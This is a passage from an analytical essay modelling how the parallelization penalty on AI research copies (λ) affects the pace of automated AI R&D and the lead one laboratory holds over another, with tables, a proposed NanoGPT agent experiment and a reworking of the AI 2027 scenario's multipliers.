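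Time between generations of models sets a limit of its own. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay before an improvement returns as a better successor system. He defines a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, so that above 1 each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. However much research effort a laboratory adds, the extra progress cannot double faster than once every

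cycle length × ln 2 ÷ ln(reproduction number)

With a three-month cycle and a reproduction number of 1.5, the doubling time is about five months. Burtsev adds that limits on coordination and parallel work may take effect before the limit in this formula does. The formula holds the reproduction number fixed, so it does not account for the possibility that more copies could make each generation a bigger advance on the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) allows for this possibility but warns that long training runs could limit the pace of progress even if each generation is a bigger advance.

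*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) is the most pessimistic about copies. It argues that tuning, scaling experiments and optimising code can run in parallel, but that insight is fundamentally serial, so extra agents do not help with new architectures or training methods. On this view, λ is close to zero for the work that matters most, and the gains come from faster thinking. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could produce a year's worth of human insights in a few days.

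This goes too far, because thirty researchers trying different approaches will usually find an insight sooner than one. The argument is stronger for insights that build on one another.

### An experiment to find the limit

Trammell suggests testing ever larger groups of AI agents on improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. NanoGPT already has a public "speedrun", a contest to train a model to a set quality as fast as possible. Researchers would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then invest in better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

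The table shows the speeds, relative to a single agent, that the two views predict for λ = 0.6. The last column is also based on a limit of 100 agents.

| Agents | Constant exponent | Limit of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 12 | 12 |
| 256 | 28 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 16 |

The two columns are identical up to 64 agents, so experiments with about eight agents, like the existing ones, cannot settle the matter. At 1,024 agents the predictions differ by a factor of four, which should be visible even in noisy data. A real curve would probably bend gradually, as in the random-ideas example. A steady fall in the exponent from one row to the next would be evidence against the power law even if the curve never went flat.

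Measuring whether the limit moves is the more informative part of the test, because it helps show which of Trammell's three cases applies. Researchers could repeat the experiment with later models and tools. Suppose better software lets the same chips run four times as many agents. If the limit has risen from 100 agents to 400, θ is 1 and the usual explosion result still holds. If it has risen only to 200, θ is 0.5, below the 0.83 that Forethought's median values require.

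As with the Kaggle scores, researchers should compare how long each group takes to reach the same result, not only what it achieves by the deadline. They should also run the experiment twice, once with a fixed number of chips per agent and once with a fixed total. Otherwise a shortage of chips for experiments could be mistaken for a limit on coordination. NanoGPT runs take minutes and are scored automatically, so the experiment would probably overestimate the limit for frontier research.

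Trammell's paper suggests a test that takes fewer resources and uses the history of the speedrun. If past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If some work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. Suppose the record contains fifty improvements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has ten. Finding all fifty would then have taken at least ten rounds, however many agents took part, so parallel work could have made the search at most five times as fast as finding them one by one.

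Such a count could mislead in either direction. A researcher may have thought of an improvement only because of an earlier one, even if the code for the two is independent. The true chain would then be longer than it looks. Or a different set of improvements, with a shorter chain, might have led to the same training speed. The agent experiment avoids both problems because each group can take whatever route it finds.

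## What the exponent does to the gap between leader and follower

Competing laboratories rarely have the same number of chips, and the one with more can run more copies of its AI researchers. How much faster this makes its research depends on λ. Suppose two laboratories each run so many copies that their human staff no longer matter. They have equally good AI and divide their chips between AI researchers and experiments in the same proportions, but the leader has k times the compute of the follower. The leader then has k times as many copies and k times as much experiment compute.

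The speedup gap is the leader's progress multiplier divided by the follower's. In Forethought's formula, the pace of software progress rises with the number of copies to the power λα, so

speedup gap from copies = k^(λα)

Experiment compute does not appear here because a progress multiplier measures how much faster a laboratory progresses with AI researchers than without them. The leader's extra chips for experiments would speed up its research in either case, so they cancel out. To find how much faster the leader progresses than the follower, we have to count those chips, and the result depends on whether the parallelization penalty applies to experiments.

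If it does, as in Forethought's main equation, k times as much thinking and experiment compute makes the whole research input k times as large before the penalty:

gap in research speed, penalty on all research input = k^λ

If the penalty falls on labour alone, k times the copies still contributes k^(λα), and the extra experiment compute contributes its full k^(1−α):

gap in research speed, penalty on labour only = k^(λα + 1 − α)

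The table shows the three gaps for a leader with five times the follower's compute and a labour weight of 0.5.

| What differs, and where the penalty falls | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| All compute, penalty on all research input | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5 |
| All compute, penalty on labour only | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |

At a λ of 0.6, five times the compute therefore makes research 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast, depending only on what one counts and where one puts the exponent. Forethought's paper applies λ in two different ways, so its main equation implies 2.6 and its worked example implies 3.6. The difference doesn't affect Forethought's own results, which hold compute fixed, but it matters when someone uses the paper to compare two laboratories.

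Researchers cannot use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time, and two simultaneous experiments may test the same idea. This supports applying the penalty to experiments as well. But a leader can also use its extra compute to run larger experiments rather than more of them, which adds no duplication. With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 on experiments and λ = 0.6 on copies, the gap is 2.7, close to the lower figure.

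### Why a smaller gap can mean a longer lead

A heavier parallelization penalty always reduces the ratio of the leader's speed to the follower's, but it also slows the leader down, which can increase the lead time. Lead time is the number of months between the leader's arrival at some level of AI and the follower's, and people who worry about a race often care about it.

Suppose the leader has 100 times the workforce of an ordinary laboratory today and the follower has 20 times. Assume also that experiment compute grows in proportion to the workforce and that the penalty applies to all research input, so a workforce N times as large makes progress N^λ times as fast. Both start at the same point and must make the progress that would take ten years at today's pace, so each needs 120 ÷ N^λ months.

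| λ | Leader arrives after | Follower arrives after | Ratio of speeds | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 months | 6.0 months | 5.0 | 4.8 months |
| 0.8 | 3.0 months | 10.9 months | 3.6 | 7.9 months |
| 0.6 | 7.6 months | 19.9 months | 2.6 | 12.3 months |
| 0.3 | 30.1 months | 48.9 months | 1.6 | 18.7 months |
| 0.1 | 75.7 months | 88.9 months | 1.2 | 13.2 months |

Going from λ = 0.6 to λ = 0.3 cuts the ratio of speeds from 2.6 to 1.6, but the lead grows by more than six months. The reason is that

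lead = leader's time × (ratio of speeds − 1)

A heavier penalty increases the first factor and reduces the second. With almost no penalty, both laboratories finish within months, which leaves little time for a lead to develop. With an extreme penalty, the extra workforce is useless and both finish together, ten years from now. In this example the lead is longest, at 18.8 months, when λ is about 0.27.

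The same numbers apply if the laboratories differ only in their number of copies and both keep experiment compute at today's level. The exponent in the first column is then the combined exponent p, and Forethought's median of 0.3 is close to the value that gives the longest lead.

The peak does not depend on how much progress the laboratories have to make, since doubling the distance doubles every time in the table. It does depend on the size of the workforces. The lead is longest when

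k^λ = ln(leader's workforce) ÷ ln(follower's workforce)

with both workforces measured against today's. With 10 and 2 times today's workforce, the peak is at a λ of 0.75, so over most of the plausible range a heavier penalty shortens the lead. With 1,000 and 200 times, the peak is at 0.16, and a heavier penalty lengthens the lead over nearly all of that range. A penalty that helps the follower in the early days of automation can therefore prolong its disadvantage later.

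The leader's advantage can be measured by how much better its AI is at a given date, as well as by lead time, and a heavier penalty always narrows this gap in ability. After six months at λ = 0.6, the leader has made 7.9 years of progress and the follower 3.0, a difference of almost five years. At λ = 0.3 they have made 2.0 and 1.2 years, a difference of nine months. A leader that wants time to check its systems for safety before a rival catches up should care mostly about lead time. A government that fears a rival's weapons or cyberattacks should care more about the gap in ability.

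### What the example leaves out

The calculation holds both speeds constant, leaves out the effect of better software on the research workforce, and assumes that neither laboratory learns from the other. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the numbers, as does accounting in more detail for who does the research and on what chips.

Human researchers narrow the gap while copies are few. Suppose each laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and adds copies that are each worth one person.

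| Leader's copies | Follower's copies | Ratio of total workforces | Speedup gap from labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

In the first row, a follower could make up for its shortage of chips by hiring 400 more people, but in the last row it would need 400,000. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that brilliant human researchers could once compensate for a lack of compute, as with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, but that this stops once AIs do all the research on both sides.

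Better chips widen the gap, because a laboratory can use them to make each copy think faster, and the penalty does not apply to speed. If the leader had the same number of copies as the follower, each five times as fast, the gap from labour would be 5^0.5, or 2.2, instead of 1.6. Dean expects Chinese chips to be about three years behind Nvidia's, and the efficiency of leading chips to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, or about 2.5 over three years. If copies ran faster in the same proportion, a fivefold advantage would consist of twice as many copies, each 2.5 times as fast, and the gap would be 1.9. This is a rough estimate, because Dean's factor describes processing power for a given area of chip, and the speed of a copy depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. A follower can also recover some of the loss by running fewer, faster copies on the chips it has. In Forethought's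 main equation, which applies the penalty to speed as well, faster chips give no more advantage than more chips.

If there is a limit to how many copies can usefully work at once, as Trammell argues, the leader reaches it first. Suppose that in the earlier example no laboratory can use more than 50 times today's workforce. At λ = 0.6 the leader needs 11.5 months instead of 7.6, the follower still needs 19.9, and the lead falls from 12.3 months to 8.4. With a limit of 20 or less, the leader's extra copies add nothing and the two arrive together. The leader would then use its surplus chips for experiments or to run its copies faster. This would preserve some advantage, but its size could not be estimated from the exponent for copies.

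#### Feedback from better software

Feedback does not change the ratio of the follower's time to the leader's. In Forethought's model, doubling the initial speedup makes the whole software explosion happen twice as fast. If the follower's research is 2.6 times slower than the leader's at the start, the follower therefore takes 2.6 times as long to reach every later level of software, whether progress is accelerating or slowing down.

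Feedback changes how long the leader takes, and therefore the size of its lead. The next table follows both laboratories through ten doublings of software, which would take 30 months at the recent pace of one every three months. The leader starts at eight times that pace, which is Forethought's median, and the follower at three times. The returns to research, r, vary by row. In every row, p is 0.3 and software has no ceiling.

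| r | Leader finishes after | Follower finishes after | Lead | Follower's doublings when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 146 days | 383 days | 237 days | 4.4 |
| 1 | 114 days | 300 days | 186 days | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 98 days | 258 days | 160 days | 3.4 |
| 2.4 | 70 days | 184 days | 114 days | 2.6 |

Stronger feedback shortens the lead in days but puts the leader further ahead in software when it finishes. With an r of 2.4, the follower is less than four months behind, but it has completed fewer than three doublings when the leader completes all ten.

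Limits on software eventually reverse this. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field in which ordinary human science would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years. A laboratory with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. A follower progressing 2.6 times more slowly would reach them after 48 to 96 days, and its software would then be as good as the leader's. The leader's advantage would last only if the leader had used that month or two to gain something else, such as better chips.

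#### Copying

A follower that has enough compute and learns the leader's methods after a delay can never fall further behind than that delay, whatever the exponent. If every important algorithm leaks within six months, the leader in the first example, at λ = 0.6, would lose half of its twelve-month lead. The parallelization penalty then affects the race mainly by determining how much progress the leader makes that can be copied. Stealing a trained model also closes the gap, but only once per theft.

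### The multipliers in AI 2027

The scenario in *AI 2027* contains a worked example of such a race. Its leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its follower is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give progress multipliers for both companies at two points, together with their compute, which is enough to calculate an exponent. They do not state one themselves, so the values in the last column are inferred:

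implied exponent = ln(ratio of multipliers) ÷ ln(ratio of compute)

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Ratio of compute | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 1.32 |
| February 2028, in the "slowdown" ending | 200 | 150 | 5 | 0.18 |

The first value cannot be a parallelization exponent, because none of the three formulas gives an exponent above 1 unless copies make each other more productive. It is above 1 because the companies are not running equally good AI. In August 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, while DeepCent is still improving Agent-2, an older model that it stole from OpenBrain. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, twice as many copies would account for a factor of 1.2, and the remaining factor of 2.0 would have to come from the better model.

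The scenario also has DeepCent going at half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". This doesn't quite match the multipliers, which put DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's speed even before its shortage of experiment compute. OpenBrain has twice the compute and is twice as fast, so with an exponent of 1, compute alone would explain the whole difference. With λ = 0.6, it explains 80% of the difference (on a logarithmic scale) if the penalty applies only to labour, 60% if it applies to all research input, and 30% if only the number of copies counts. "Mainly" is fair if the deficit includes experiment compute.

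The size of that deficit is not entirely clear either. The main text gives China 10% of the world's AI compute, almost all of it working for DeepCent. A footnote puts 60% of the national total in DeepCent's main computing centre and another 15% elsewhere, on less important work. If only that 75% is counted, OpenBrain has 2.7 times DeepCent's compute and the implied exponent falls to 0.93. If only the main centre is counted, the exponent falls to 0.76. Both exponents are still far above the combined exponent of 0.3.

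By February 2028 the comparison is much closer to the one in the formulas. The American government has merged the chips of five rival companies into OpenBrain, so OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, and two months earlier the companies' AIs were of similar ability. Because the scenario defines a multiplier relative to the same company without AI, the formula for copies only applies. The combined exponent is then 0.18, so λ is 0.36 if α is 0.5.

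This exponent is lower than the 0.32 implied by the scenario's supplement on takeoff. An exponent of 0.32 would put DeepCent's multiplier at about 120 instead of 150. The discrepancy may only reflect rounding, since a DeepCent multiplier of 140 would imply an exponent of 0.22 and one of 160 would imply 0.14. OpenBrain's newest model is also somewhat better than DeepCent's by this point, which would explain part of the difference in multipliers and leave even less of it to the extra copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their multipliers "highly uncertain estimates" and attribute anything above about 25 to better judgement about which experiments to run. Judgement that both companies share raises both multipliers by the same factor, so a multiplier of 200 is compatible with a very small gap between the companies.

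A ratio of 1.33 still understates how much faster OpenBrain is moving. American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. DeepCent's multiplier of 150 cannot already include this slowdown, because without the attacks it would be 250, higher than OpenBrain's, on a fifth of the compute. Applying the slowdown separately raises the ratio to 2.2. OpenBrain also has five times the experiment compute, which, with a weight of 0.5, multiplies the ratio by another 2.2, so its software would improve about five times as fast as DeepCent's. Most of that advantage comes from experiment compute and sabotage, and very little from having more AI researchers.

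The scenario's lead times offer a weak check on its speeds. If the leader is faster by a constant ratio, the follower's lag grows each month by 1 minus the inverse of that ratio, so a ratio of 2.5 adds 0.6 months of lag per month. In the version where OpenBrain does not slow down, DeepCent is two months behind in August 2027 and three months behind in November. The lag therefore grows by one month, not the 1.8 months that a ratio of 2.5 implies. That would fit a ratio of about 1.5, but the lags are rounded to whole months, which is too coarse to reliably separate 1.5 from 2.5.

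These multipliers describe a 2025 scenario. A newer model from the same group, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicts smaller speedups before automation is complete.

### Arguments about who would win

Published arguments about the strategic side of an intelligence explosion tend to start from chips and include little about λ. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that whoever starts with the most AI chips and the best algorithms will have the fastest software explosion and reach advanced capabilities first. They expect that if the explosion is large enough for the frontrunner to pull very far ahead, power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. They don't estimate how much faster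 a given advantage in chips would make the frontrunner.

How far the leader pulls ahead depends on the exponent, λ. Suppose the leader has five times the follower's chips, both start with equally good software, r is 1.2, and the penalty applies to all research input. At λ = 0.6, by the time the leader has doubled its software ten times, it is 6.6 doublings ahead, so its software is almost 100 times as good in Forethought's units. At λ = 0.3, it is four doublings ahead, a factor of 16. The leader finishes first in both cases, but its lead at λ = 0.6 looks much more like pulling very far ahead.

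Davidson and colleagues also describe explosions in which progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves chip designs or builds more chip factories, as well as improving software. They expect these explosions to spread power more widely, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain, and countries such as China and the Gulf states could build up their industry quickly. The chips each side owned at the start would then no longer fix the ratio k. In one of their scenarios, the software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and slower explosions based on chips follow. A follower would then have time to catch up in software, and the exponent would matter less than who could add compute fastest.

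AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also emphasizes chips. It expects the crucial period of the intelligence explosion in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would still be catching up and Chinese laboratories would probably still depend partly on smuggled chips. The group agrees that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came only in the 2030s. The argument therefore depends on timing, and the group's own newer model gives later dates. It also depends on λ, because a lower exponent makes an advantage in chips matter less. Suppose China's progress in chipmaking cut an American leader's chip advantage from fivefold to twofold. At λ = 0.6, with the penalty applied only to labour, the gap in research speed would fall from 3.6-fold to 1.7-fold. At λ = 0.3, it would fall from 2.8-fold to 1.6-fold.

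Governments can also try to change k directly. In *AI 2027*, the American government considers giving OpenBrain its domestic rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. With 2.5 times the compute, its research would be 1.7 times as fast at λ = 0.6 if the penalty falls on all research input, and 2.1 times as fast if it falls on labour only. If OpenBrain used the extra chips only to run more copies, its research would be 1.3 times as fast.

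Within the usual range of λ, taking compute away from the follower delays it by about the same number of months. In the example with 100 and 20 times today's workforce, halving the follower's compute delays its arrival by 10.3 months at λ = 0.6 and by 11.3 months at λ = 0.3. At λ = 1 the delay is only 6 months, because a follower with no parallelization penalty needs little time to begin with. If extra copies add little, export controls therefore change the ratio of speeds less, but the delay they cause isn't necessarily shorter.
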